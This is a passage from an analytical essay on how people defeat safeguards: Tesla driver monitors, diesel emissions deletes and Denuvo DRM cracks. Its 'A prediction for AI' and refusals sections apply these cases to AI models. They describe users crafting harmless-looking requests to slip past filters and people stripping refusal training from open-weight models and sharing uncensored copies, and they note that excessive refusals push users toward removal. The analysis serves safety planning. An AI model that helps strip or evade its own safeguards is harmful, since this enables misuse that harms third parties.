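A camera facing the driver measures something closer to attention, because it can follow the head and eyes. The Model 3s in the Tesla study already had one, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor drivers. Tesla later added camera monitoring to cars already on the road through wireless software updates, whereas car makers in 1974 could improve only the cars they had not yet built.

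Crash investigators pressed for a better check. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. Among the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and it called Tesla's driver engagement system weak. These figures do not separate drivers who had fitted a defeat device from those who had looked away.

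In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States to update their software. The update enlarged the warnings, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%) had been updated, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

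Four months after the recall, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. One part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could switch it off while moving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks after releasing it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

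The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence of failure, because two million cars would have some crashes even with a good safeguard. The agency asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which it would need to calculate crash rates. The camera test is more damaging, because if covering the lens brought back the old pattern of warnings, a driver could undo part of the remedy in seconds. The change in sensitivity is also a reminder that a manufacturer can remotely loosen a safeguard as well as tighten it.

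### Doll heads in China

Tesla was slower to use cabin cameras in China, where they raised concerns about what happened to the data. According to Hilotin's *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*, Tesla said in 2021 that it had not activated them in cars for the Chinese market. In 2026, it began using them to supervise some drivers there. By June of that year, Chinese online shops were selling small plastic heads to put in front of the camera. Electrek reports that the heads cost $20 to $50 and that sellers listed them as "travel companions" or dashboard decorations. Some sold screens that showed blinking eyes instead. One owner reportedly used a figurine resembling the actor Dwayne Johnson and drove for half an hour without a warning.

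The direction of a driver's face is a better proxy for attention than force on the wheel, but it is still a proxy. In August 2026, about two months after the reports of doll heads, China's market regulator announced a recall of 2,740,642 Chinese-built Teslas whose monitoring did not warn drivers who looked away from the road. Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026) reports that most of them would get the remedy over the air. The update adds the camera to the torque sensor, so a driver who already uses a weight would also need a doll head to fool both. The head costs perhaps $30 and would be enough unless Tesla also trains the software to recognise plastic faces.

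China has meanwhile raised the legal risk for drivers. In February 2026 its Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which sets a standard for courts across the country. The case established that a driver who uses an illegally installed device to evade monitoring remains fully responsible, even from another seat. According to China Daily's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), a man named Wang had been drinking when he switched on assisted driving. He used such a device, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by who found him asleep called the police. A court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan, about $580.

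The ruling raises F, the penalty, but probably does little to raise p, the chance of being caught. Passers-by noticed Wang because his car was blocking a road, not because anyone had detected the device. He had also been drinking, so a sober driver cannot tell from his sentence what the penalty would be for using the device alone.

A mandatory standard puts more of the burden on manufacturers. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that GB 47955-2026 will set safety requirements for partial automation in China from 1 January 2027, covering how the system interacts with the driver, what data the car records and how makers train users. Gasgoo also reported that a draft from earlier in 2026 required cars to check continuously for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, and to give increasingly strong warnings. Requiring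 both checks makes cheating harder, but people can still design better dummies, so the rule's effect will depend partly on whether makers keep revising the checks after the cars have passed their tests.

### How many drivers use these devices

The bypass rate is unknown because there are no surveys of wheel weights and plastic heads like those of the 1974 interlock. The only evidence is product listings, customer reviews and a few anecdotes, which show that some drivers buy these devices but not whether it is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

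The cars' own data would not easily show which drivers use a weight. Tesla could count the warnings it issues, but a driver might get none either because he is attentive or because he has a weight on the wheel. A perfectly steady force on the wheel for an hour might indicate a weight.

Hacked devices that unlock driving software are easier to detect than weights. Electrek reports that Tesla acted against more than 100,000 cars whose owners had used such devices to get its most advanced driving software in countries that had not approved it. Those owners wanted an extra feature and were not necessarily hiding inattention, so the figure does not estimate how many drivers use weights. It does show that many owners will buy a device to get round a software restriction.

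### A prediction for AI

Many AI safeguards also test a stand-in. A model trained to refuse harmful requests, or a filter placed in front of it, has access only to the text, not to why someone is asking or what they will do with the answer. People with harmful purposes can therefore try to write requests that look harmless. The safeguard may also refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, and, as with the torque sensor, such false alarms will make ordinary users want it removed.

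The driver-monitoring cases suggest that when a safeguard tests a stand-in for what it is meant to ensure, such as force on the steering wheel in place of attention, people will defeat it by supplying the stand-in. They also suggest that such a safeguard will last only if its maker can keep updating the test. The alcohol interlock, which also tests a stand-in, is a partial exception because its users are supervised, but few products come with that much supervision.

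If the prediction is right, any one trick against a hosted model should stop working soon after the developer learns of it, though new tricks will keep appearing. A trick that works on a downloaded model should work for as long as someone has the file, because the developer cannot update it. If a filter that nobody updated withstood serious attempts to fool it for a year or more, that would count against the prediction.

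## Removal of diesel emissions controls

Removing the emissions controls from a diesel truck adds almost no risk for the owner, whereas a driver who fools an attention monitor endangers himself along with everyone else on the road. The loss of protection, L in the earlier inequality, therefore hardly deters the truck owner.

### What the controls do and what they cost

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx). EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) describes the equipment manufacturers add to reduce both. A valve feeds part of the exhaust back through the engine so that less NOx forms, and a filter traps the soot. Most newer trucks also spray diesel exhaust fluid, a solution of urea in water, into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. Software controls this equipment, and a diagnostic system turns on a warning light when something fails.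 A modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, roughly a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s.

The owner pays to keep this equipment working. The fluid is fairly cheap. According to *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which the Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental groups submitted, a $3.50 gallon treats about 50 gallons of diesel. A truck that burns 15,000 gallons of diesel a year therefore needs about $1,050 worth of fluid. Repairs and time off the road can cost much more, and the controls also somewhat reduce power and fuel economy.

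An owner could save the $1,050 by letting the fluid tank run dry or filling it with water. To prevent this, regulators had manufacturers build in a forced loss of power, called a derate. If the sensors indicate missing or diluted fluid, or tampering, the engine limits the vehicle's speed. The California Air Resources Board (2026) reports that under federal guidance from 2007 to 2013, a truck slowed to 5 mph within four hours of a fault, and that a 2023 rule relaxed this. Under that rule, a long-haul truck is first limited to 65 mph and drops to 25 mph only after 164 hours of driving. The derate is an interlock, and a driver with a broken sensor cannot clear it by adding fluid.

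The benefits of diesel emissions controls go to people who have no say in whether the controls are removed. The California Attorney General's *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), which 18 states and the District of Columbia joined, explains that NOx worsens asthma and helps form ozone and fine particles, and that fine particles cause early deaths. Exposure is highest along freight routes, where residents are more likely to be poor or belong to ethnic minorities.

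### Makers who cheated the test

Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test and ran the full controls only during that test. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

Cummins, an American engine maker, later settled a case involving more vehicles. EPA's *2024 Cummins Inc. Vehicle Emission Control Violations Settlement* covers 630,000 Ram pickups from model years 2013 to 2019, whose software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and weakened them in normal driving. Those trucks and about 330,000 later ones also had undisclosed software features. Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion in penalties, recall the 630,000 trucks, and repair at least 85% of them within three years.

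EPA's laboratory discovered the software in 2018 while testing trucks from the 2019 model year, about five years after Cummins began selling trucks with it. But because every truck of a given model runs the same code, a regulator who finds the software in one truck knows it is in all of them, and a recall can replace it on all of them. When owners remove the controls themselves, inspectors have to find each truck separately, and an owner who has paid for the removal is unlikely to answer a recall.

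### Delete tunes

Owners and workshops remove emissions controls that worked when the truck left the factory. The trade calls this "deleting" them. It requires a delete tune, a file that reprograms the engine to run without the controls and without a warning light. A workshop can then replace the filter and catalyst with a hollow pipe. In tests for the EPA, pickups with all their controls removed or disabled emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as before and 15 to 40 times as much particulate matter. Retuning the engine could triple NOx even with the filter and catalyst still in place.

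Although anyone could in principle copy such a file, sellers typically lock each copy to a single vehicle by its identification number, so every customer has to buy one. This left a sales record for roughly every deleted truck, which allowed EPA to count the trucks.

Deleting emissions controls can cost more than replacing them. In Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting*, Steve Hoke, president of Diesel Emissions Service, describes owners who spent $5,000 to have the exhaust-recirculation system deleted when they could have replaced it for $1,200. His company makes its money from emissions equipment, so he has an interest in the comparison. If he is right, those owners wanted something besides a cheap repair, such as more power or no further trouble with the system.

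### How many trucks

EPA's 2020 study used evidence from about five years of civil investigations, chiefly sales records from 26 companies. It covered pickups weighing 8,500 to 14,000 pounds fully loaded, and counted only full deletes, meaning trucks with all their emissions hardware removed or disabled. EPA confirmed that 352,109 trucks had been fully deleted between 2009 and 2019. Where it had only a distributor's records, it assumed that the distributor made 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales and scaled the number up, which brought the total to 557,478, or about 15% of the pickups in this class from model year 2003 or later. EPA expected these trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx and 5,000 tons of particulate matter over their remaining lives.

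EPA stated that this was not an estimate of how common tampering is. Investigators had targeted suspected sellers rather than sampling trucks at random. The study left out partial tampering, other kinds of vehicle, and 12 product lines for which EPA had no sales data, so the true number is probably higher. The 15% is also rough because EPA divided sales through 2019 by the number of trucks registered in 2016.

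The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart*, a podcast about an audit of the enforcement programme, gives a much higher figure. Gerhart said that "no one really knows" how widespread the problem is, but that the rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks, counting partial tampering and sellers EPA had not yet identified. That was one EPA enforcement official's estimate, and Gerhart gave no calculation for it.

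The measured rate of tampering among heavy trucks in California depends greatly on who checks them. The California Air Resources Board found signs of tampering in 0.5% of the diagnostic reports that owners submitted, but in 10 to 15% of trucks at roadside inspections, where inspectors pick out vehicles that seem to pollute heavily.

| Source of the figure | Vehicles covered | Share tampered with |
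|---|---|---|
| Sellers' records, confirmed sales only | Pickups, model year 2003 or later | 9% |
| Sellers' records, scaled up | Pickups, model year 2003 or later | 15% |
| One enforcement official's estimate | All diesel trucks | Up to 40% |
| Diagnostic data submitted by owners | Heavy trucks in California | 0.5% |
| Targeted roadside inspections | Heavy trucks in California | 10–15% |

Even the 15% added a lot of air pollution. The podcast attributes about 75% of the emissions from all diesel trucks to the deleted pickups. EPA's figures support that share for NOx from this class of pickup, but not for all diesel trucks. EPA estimates that the deleted pickups emit as much NOx as 9.7 million intact ones, and that only about 3.2 million intact ones from 2003 or later remained.

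### Why enforcement went after sellers

The Clean Air Act lets EPA act against anyone who tampers with emissions controls, but half a million owners are too many to pursue. The agency also cannot keep a tampered truck off the road. States can refuse to register it, but their laws vary and EPA may not delegate its own enforcement to them. A few dozen companies made the tunes, so EPA concentrated on manufacturers, dealers and workshops that routinely deleted controls. In the few years up to November 2020, it resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices.

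Fines for sellers are large in total but can be small per device. Fleet Maintenance reports that Meyer Distributing, a parts supplier, agreed in early January 2026 to pay $7.4 million for selling more than 90,000 defeat devices. That is about $82 per device, less than 2% of the legal maximum of $4,527. Cummins paid about $1,700 for each truck in its settlement.

There is no good evidence that the campaign reduced tampering. The Inspector General's office found that EPA had set no measure that could show a reduction. Of the 25 targets due in the 2021 fiscal year, 16 were unmet or too vague to check. The chair of the programme's steering committee, when asked how the agency knew it was succeeding, said defeat devices had become harder to find through online search engines. That could mean that fewer were being sold or that sellers had become more discreet.

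The evidence that inspections deter removal is a little better. EPA's figures by state imply that owners had removed the emissions controls from 2.7% of the newer diesel pickups in California, compared with 9.1% in New Jersey, the next lowest, and 25.6% in North Dakota, the highest. California requires regular smog checks for most diesel pickups, and a truck without its emissions controls should fail. But EPA worked out each state's share from invoices in 18 cases, and some sellers may have avoided shipping to California.

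Forced power loss may also have reduced tampering. California's inspectors found tampering on 12.4% of heavy trucks with engines from 2010 to 2012, and on 5.7% of those with engines from 2013 onwards, when manufacturers generally tied power loss to the diagnostic system. The Air Resources Board attributes the difference to the power loss, but the older trucks had also had more years to break down, giving their owners more reason to tamper.

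### The American retreat, 2025–2026

In August 2025, EPA issued guidance asking manufacturers to reprogram existing vehicles so that a fault would reduce their power later and by less. Farm machines, which used to drop to idle 4 hours after a fault, could now run for up to 100 hours. By the following summer, according to EPA's timeline, manufacturers had made the new software available for over a million engines.

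In November, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison. Lake had directed his employees to disable the diagnostic systems on 344 heavy commercial vehicles, including school buses and fire trucks. He said the vehicles needed the change to run reliably in harsh winters. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who had pressed for the pardon, called the prosecution "weaponized".

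On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department ended all criminal cases over tampering with diagnostic systems. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen pending prosecutions and over 20 investigations. The order relied on defence lawyers' argument that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain the diagnostic software, so tampering with it can only be a civil offence. An internal memo showed that EPA's career lawyers disagreed, and no appeals court had ruled on the question. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had made defeat devices an enforcement priority (Guillén, 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*). Civil penalties remain available, but Fleet Maintenance reports that EPA administrator Lee Zeldin has said stopping the devices is not a priority.

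In March 2026, EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Sensor Guidance Letter* (2026) told manufacturers that they could replace the sensors that check fluid quality with sensors that measure NOx. This need not weaken the safeguard, because fluid quality is only a proxy for clean exhaust, while NOx is the pollutant itself. Measuring NOx should cause fewer false alarms and make it harder to pass the check with the wrong fluid.

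The July proposal (EPA, 2026) went much further. It would end forced power loss on new highway engines and new off-road machines and replace it with lights or sounds. EPA also asked whether manufacturers should be able to make the same change on vehicles already in use. A driver could then fill the tank with water and tolerate the alerts, which the Air Resources Board describes as a 90-second warning every hour. The Board's roadside inspectors have already found trucks with tape over the warning light.

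EPA took comments until late August and had not issued a final rule by late November. On 16 November, Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026) described the changes as still under review. Eight days later, FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) reported that truck makers were planning around "down-to-the-wire" rules, with some 2027 engines possibly only weeks away. For now, forced power loss remains in place in its relaxed form.

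### Broken sensors or a reward for tampering

EPA's case for its proposal rests on false alarms. A failed sensor can cut a truck's power even when the tank is full of good fluid and the exhaust is clean. In 2021 a sensor error caused failures across all brands and led to an industry-wide recall. Zeldin said he had heard complaints from drivers and farmers in all 50 states, and the proposal cites lost harvests and stranded vehicles. In 2023, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, EPA already expected that gentler power loss would make operators less likely to disable the controls completely.

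Critics accept that some sensors are bad but object to ending forced power loss as the remedy. NRDC argues that power loss is the main way to ensure compliance, and that removing it invites people to run without fluid, which can raise a truck's emissions as much as a hundredfold. The Air Resources Board objects that EPA relied on anecdotes and did not survey truck fleets. EPA had obtained failure data from 14 large manufacturers, but the board could not find the analysis in the public record. The timing also supports the critics, because EPA allowed the more reliable sensors in March and proposed to abolish power loss in July, too soon to know whether the sensors had solved the problem.

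EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) estimates that the proposal, which also shortens warranties, would save $12 billion and keep nearly 90% of the NOx reductions expected from the 2023 rule. According to the Air Resources Board, EPA never estimated how many more owners would tamper. The board forecasts that tampering among heavy trucks in California would rise from 2% to 4.4% and cause about 1,500 additional early deaths by 2050. NRDC calculated that if 2% of heavy trucks nationwide ran without fluid, 16,200 to 37,300 people would die early by 2055. The board's increase to 4.4% comes from the comparison of older and newer engines, which has weaknesses, and NRDC's 2% is an assumption. Both forecasts are still more useful than leaving the effect out, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

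Both sides may be right about different owners. Forced power loss deters owners who would otherwise skip the diesel exhaust fluid. But it also gives owners whose trucks keep stopping for no reason a motive to buy a delete tune, which disables the forced power loss along with the rest of the emissions controls. Abolishing forced power loss could lead to fewer full deletes but more owners filling the fluid tank with water, and nobody has good data on which effect would be larger.

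However, false alarms cannot explain most of the tampering that EPA counted. About 63% of the deleted pickups in its study were built without a system that uses exhaust fluid, so faulty fluid sensors could not have slowed them down. Owners had also deleted about half of all the trucks by age three, when expensive repairs should still be rare. Much of the demand probably came from people who wanted more power or better fuel economy, or who expected trouble later.

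The politics favoured the owners anyway, because their losses were easier to identify. A farmer whose tractor stops during the harvest knows what he lost and can tell the head of the EPA about it at a state fair, but nobody can say whose asthma attack a particular truck caused. Faults also helped turn drivers against the seat-belt interlock before its repeal in 1974, but the interlock protected the drivers who complained about it, whereas emissions controls mostly protect other people.

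### What this suggests about refusals

Like emissions controls, a model's refusals inconvenience the user and mostly protect strangers. If the diesel pattern holds, removing refusals will become a trade in which a few specialists do the technical work and supply many users who could not do it themselves. In public, they will usually defend it by pointing to harmless requests that a model refused by mistake, rather than by arguing that people should get help with harmful projects. Developers whose models refuse too much will give them plenty of examples.

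The comparison with diesel would fail if removing AI safeguards remained something scattered hobbyists did for themselves, with no suppliers that other users relied on. It would also fail if the people campaigning for unrestricted models seldom mentioned mistaken refusals.

Roughly one diesel pickup in seven had its emissions controls removed, and those trucks produced three-quarters of the class's NOx. Even a low bypass rate can therefore account for most of the damage, and harm from AI misuse could be even more concentrated. Developers can reduce mistaken refusals, which will likely weaken the political case for removing safeguards. This will probably have less effect on demand for removal, because some users, like the owners who removed controls from trucks with no exhaust fluid system, want what the safeguard is meant to block.

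## Cracking of digital rights management

Sellers of delete tunes have to stop customers from copying the file, so they lock each copy to one truck. Publishers of films, music and games have the same problem on a far larger scale. Many use digital rights management (DRM), software that lets buyers use a work only on the publisher's terms, for example on one computer or for a limited time.

### A lock sold with its key

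Encryption usually protects a message from outsiders, and the recipient wants it to work. DRM uses encryption to restrict the recipient. Someone who buys an encrypted film has to be able to watch it, so the player must contain the key, and the decrypted video must at some point pass through a machine the buyer owns. The publisher can hide the key well, but buyers can search for it at home for as long as they like.

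Few buyers have the skill to find it, and few need it. Four engineers at Microsoft, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), based their explanation on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

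"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" uses "darknet" to mean every channel through which people share copies, including friends who swap discs. If its assumptions hold, one unprotected copy can supply everyone. People who download that copy never encounter the protection, so its strength makes no difference to them.

The engineers also described a weakness they called "break once, break everywhere", in which someone who breaks a protection scheme on one machine can pass on a copyable defeat, a method that works on all the others.

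### What each user pays

Let K be the cost of the first break, N the number of people who end up using it, and c the small cost to each of them of finding and installing the result. If they shared the cost of the break equally, each would pay

K/N + c

Defeating a mechanical interlock costs C per machine, however many people have already defeated theirs. In this invented example, C is $50. An expert spends six months, worth $50,000, breaking the protection on a game, and each later user spends $1 worth of effort. The last column gives the figures if the publisher makes the break ten times as expensive.

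| Number of users | Interlock, C = $50 | Game, K = $50,000 | Game, K = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50,001 | $500,001 |
| 100 | $50 | $501 | $5,001 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $6 | $51 |
| 200,000 | $50 | $1.25 | $3.50 |

The game is far better protected than the interlock against a single user, but far worse protected when 200,000 users share the cost of breaking it. Making the break ten times as expensive would then add only $2.25 to each user's share, while the same improvement to the interlock would add $450 per machine.

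Crackers, the people who break the protection, often give their cracks away, so later users usually face only c. K still matters because someone must be able and willing to spend the time to make the first crack. A higher K delays that crack and may prevent it for a title that few people want. Once the protection is broken, the publisher can deter users only through c, the risk of punishment, or what they lose by using the cracked copy.

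### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption about fast connections was the weakest in 2002, when most people still used slow modems. Biddle and colleagues noted that networks at the time worked very well for music, but that only determined or very thrifty people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. Faster connections have since removed most of that obstacle.

People's willingness to copy varies more. The engineers expected companies to stay mostly within the law and to police their own networks. They also warned that DRM could drive buyers away, because a locked song is less useful than the free copy it competes with. They concluded that a vendor would probably earn more by selling unlocked files and competing on price and convenience.

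"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" assumes that some users will always have a copyable version, but it leaves out how long they take to get one. The paper observes that every software copy-protection scheme deployed by 2002 had been broken. Since then, some schemes have held for years. Microsoft's Xbox One console resisted piracy for much of its commercial life, and most games protected by Denuvo went uncracked between 2020 and 2025. The assumption may still be right in the long run, but a publisher can make a good deal of money before a scheme is broken.

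### DVDs and the ban on circumvention

The film industry encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System. Programmers broke it soon after home computers and internet connections could handle video files, and their program, DeCSS, let anyone decrypt a disc.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, had already made it illegal to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the law also forbids distributing tools or instructions for doing so, and that anyone harmed by a bypass can sue. The ban did not stop the DeCSS code from spreading across websites and newsgroups, and people even printed it on T-shirts.

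Copyright law worked better against services that rights holders could locate. Rights holders got most of the early websites that offered music files removed by writing to universities and internet providers. Napster, which let users search one another's music collections, kept its index on its own computers, so courts could order it to block songs. As the index shrank, users left. These actions raised c, since people had to look harder for a copy, but they did not remove the copies people already had.

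When the Environmental Protection Agency shuts down a diesel workshop that disables emissions controls, the workshop's future customers have to find another one. Prosecuting someone who has already released a crack stops only that person's future cracks, because people can still copy the one already released.

DVDs nevertheless sold extremely well. A broken lock need not ruin a business if most customers find it easier to buy or rent.

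### Denuvo

Denuvo is software that publishers add to PC games to stop people from tampering with the ordinary copy protection. Its maker, an Austrian company of the same name, belongs to the security firm Irdeto. Denuvo ties a game to the buyer's hardware, limits the number of activations and contacts a server from time to time. It also hides its checks inside layers of deliberately obscure code, so that a cracker needs a long time to find and remove them.

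Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* traces how long each generation lasted.

| Period | How long the protection held |
|---|---|
| First version, 2014 | About a month |
| 2016 version | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Often less than a day |
| From about 2018, with another layer of obscure code | Weeks or months, until crackers caught up in 2019 |
| 2020–2025 | Most games remained uncracked |
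| Early 2026 | Hours, for several major releases |

The long quiet period depended on how few people were trying to crack Denuvo. Between 2020 and 2025 there were apparently only two, known as Empress and voices38, and when they did crack a game, it was usually long after its release. K was high partly because hardly anyone had the skill, patience and free time. That scarcity kept the protection working for years, but a third person with a better idea could defeat it.

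Digital rights management can also cause problems for paying customers. Many complain that Denuvo makes games stutter, which the company denies, and a game that needs its activation server will stop working if the server closes. Pirates with a fully cracked copy have neither problem, as Biddle and colleagues would have predicted.

### What a few weeks are worth

Big games earn much of their money soon after release, so a publisher can profit from protection that it expects to fail. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated the size of this benefit. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

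Volckmann studied only games protected by Denuvo. This avoids the bias in comparing protected games with unprotected ones, since publishers tend to protect the games they expect to sell best. Crackers broke some of the games within days, others after months and some not at all. He treated this timing as largely random, according to TweakTown, and compared the sales of cracked games with those of similar games that had not yet been cracked.

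Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a game lost about 20% of its revenue if it was cracked in the first week, about 5% if it was cracked after six weeks, and practically none if it was cracked after twelve. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19%, whereas Heise's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

Suppose a game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. By these estimates, a crack in the first week costs the publisher $10 million, and one after six weeks costs $2.5 million. Protection for the first six weeks is therefore worth about $7.5 million, the next six weeks are worth at most another $2.5 million, and everything after that is worth almost nothing. Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection with minimal losses, and might gain buyers who dislike it. Some publishers do remove it, including Capcom,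 which took it out of *Monster Hunter: World* and *Resident Evil Village* some time after their release.

The study's main weakness is that Volckmann had no sales figures and instead used the number of user reviews and the number of people playing. Both leave out most pirates, since Steam accepts reviews only from accounts that have the game. But reviews could exaggerate the loss if the enthusiasts who write most of them are also quick to download a crack. Player counts could understate it because they include earlier buyers who still play. Neither measure accounts for discounts, which affect revenue directly.

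The timing of cracks may not be random. The handful of crackers who choose which games to work on may prefer popular ones, whose sales rise and fall differently from those of other games. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general pattern that later cracks reduce sales less. That pattern is plausible anyway, because a crack can't take away sales that a publisher has already made.

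Games kept about four-fifths of their revenue even when a free copy was available almost from the start. Most paying customers either preferred to pay or did not think using the crack was worth the trouble.

### One technique for nearly every game

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a demonstration and explanation of a new way to bypass Denuvo. Software running beneath Windows intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns false results, leaving the game almost unchanged. Others soon adapted the method to one game after another. *Resident Evil Requiem* was bypassed about an hour after its release, and PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that a bypass for *Pragmata* was circulating two days before its release.

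By spring 2026, CrackWatch, a forum that tracks these releases, listed every Denuvo game outside virtual reality as cracked or bypassed. HotHardware describes the list as covering single-player games. Previously, crackers had to take apart each game's protection separately, so every game had its own K. The new method took one large effort to develop but comparatively little to adapt to each game, so older games lost their protection along with new ones.

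The bypass took little effort to produce but was risky to use, because people had to turn off important Windows security features and give an unofficial program complete control of their computers. Tom's Hardware warned that if the method became popular, a bug in that program could leave hundreds of thousands of machines open to attackers. The developers supplied scripts for turning the security features back on after playing, though the magazine doubted that many people would use them. This raises L in the earlier inequality, because the user gives up his own protection.

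Some pirates took the risk seriously. Popular distributors of pirated games refused to carry the first bypasses and changed their minds only after the developers made the method less drastic. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* (2026) reports that FitGirl, one of the best-known distributors, clearly labels the bypasses. Conventional cracks, which remove Denuvo's checks from the game and leave Windows alone, also remained popular. During the summer, voices38 produced them faster, and in September released five in a single day.

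Irdeto announced at the end of March that it was working on more secure versions of Denuvo, and promised that they would not slow games down or run beneath Windows. The promise protected paying customers but limited what Irdeto could do. One developer of the bypass claimed that Denuvo would never detect it reliably from inside Windows. TechSpot reported that one newly protected collection remained secure for a few days instead of a few hours. By Volckmann's estimates, a few days would save a publisher very little.

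More frequent online checks might work better, but they would lock out paying customers whose connection fails. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* suggests that publishers may move towards games that run only while connected to a server, or accept more piracy at launch.

At least one publisher, Take-Two, has begun to do without Denuvo. PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов* reports that *NBA 2K27* came out without it, for the first time in several years. The same site's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25* reports that Take-Two also removed it from *PGA Tour 2K25*. That game was long past its first twelve weeks, so removing Denuvo made sense regardless of the bypass. Leaving it out of a new release is better evidence that Take-Two no longer thought it worth having.

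### Denuvo goes to court

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks for 26 games. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of the games, so it relied on the DMCA's ban on circumvention. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo wants damages and an order that would also cover future games. voices38 replied on Reddit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

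The suit most clearly affected people it did not name. DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the new bypasses, disbanded within two weeks. *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (TweakTown, 2026) reports that a member cited legal action as a concern. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that the group had released bypasses for more than 60 games. It also reports a forum user's suggestion that others could continue the work without much difficulty because every bypass contains the code.

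Denuvo has had less success with voices38. In October the court let it demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord had no email address, phone number or internet address on file for the deleted account, and that Reddit objected and supplied nothing. Valve handed over records for seven accounts, with seven different email addresses and billing or login data that pointed to several countries. In late November Denuvo asked for another 90 days to identify the cracker, who had published a new crack a few days earlier.

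The threat of prosecution can deter some crackers, and when only a few people can do the work, losing one group may delay further cracks. The threat does much less to deter the many people who download cracked games. Even if Denuvo wins in court, it could not recover the copies, although a court order would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed.

### A prediction for AI

The DRM cases suggest that the value of a safeguard inside a file that users hold lies in how long it delays removal. An open-weight model is such a file, so if the prediction is right, its refusal training will last until one capable person decides to remove it, after which others can download the uncensored copy. Developers should therefore judge a more resistant safeguard by how many weeks or months it adds and how useful that extra time is.

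Twelve weeks of protection is probably less useful to an AI developer than to a game publisher. It can secure nearly all the game revenue that piracy threatens, because most people who want a new game want it soon. But someone who wants a model's help with a crime can often wait twelve weeks, and the model will be just as capable when the safeguard fails. The delay reduces harm mainly if other people use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software flaws that the model could help attackers exploit.

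The prediction would lose support if a popular open-weight model kept its refusals for years while capable people tried to remove them, or if someone removed them but the altered copy never spread beyond a small group.

Developers should also be cautious about using past delays to predict future ones. Based on Denuvo's record in 2025, a publisher would have expected months of protection, but a few months later a new game's protection might last only hours. If someone finds an equally general way to remove refusals, it will work on the models people have already downloaded as well as on the next one.

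## Removing the reason to bypass a safeguard

Most protection schemes, including Denuvo, are designed to make a bypass difficult, which means raising the cost C in the earlier inequality. A designer can also lower B, the benefit of the bypass, so that fewer people want to bypass the safeguard. The best evidence on how well this works comes from factory machines and game consoles.

### How often operators defeat machine guards

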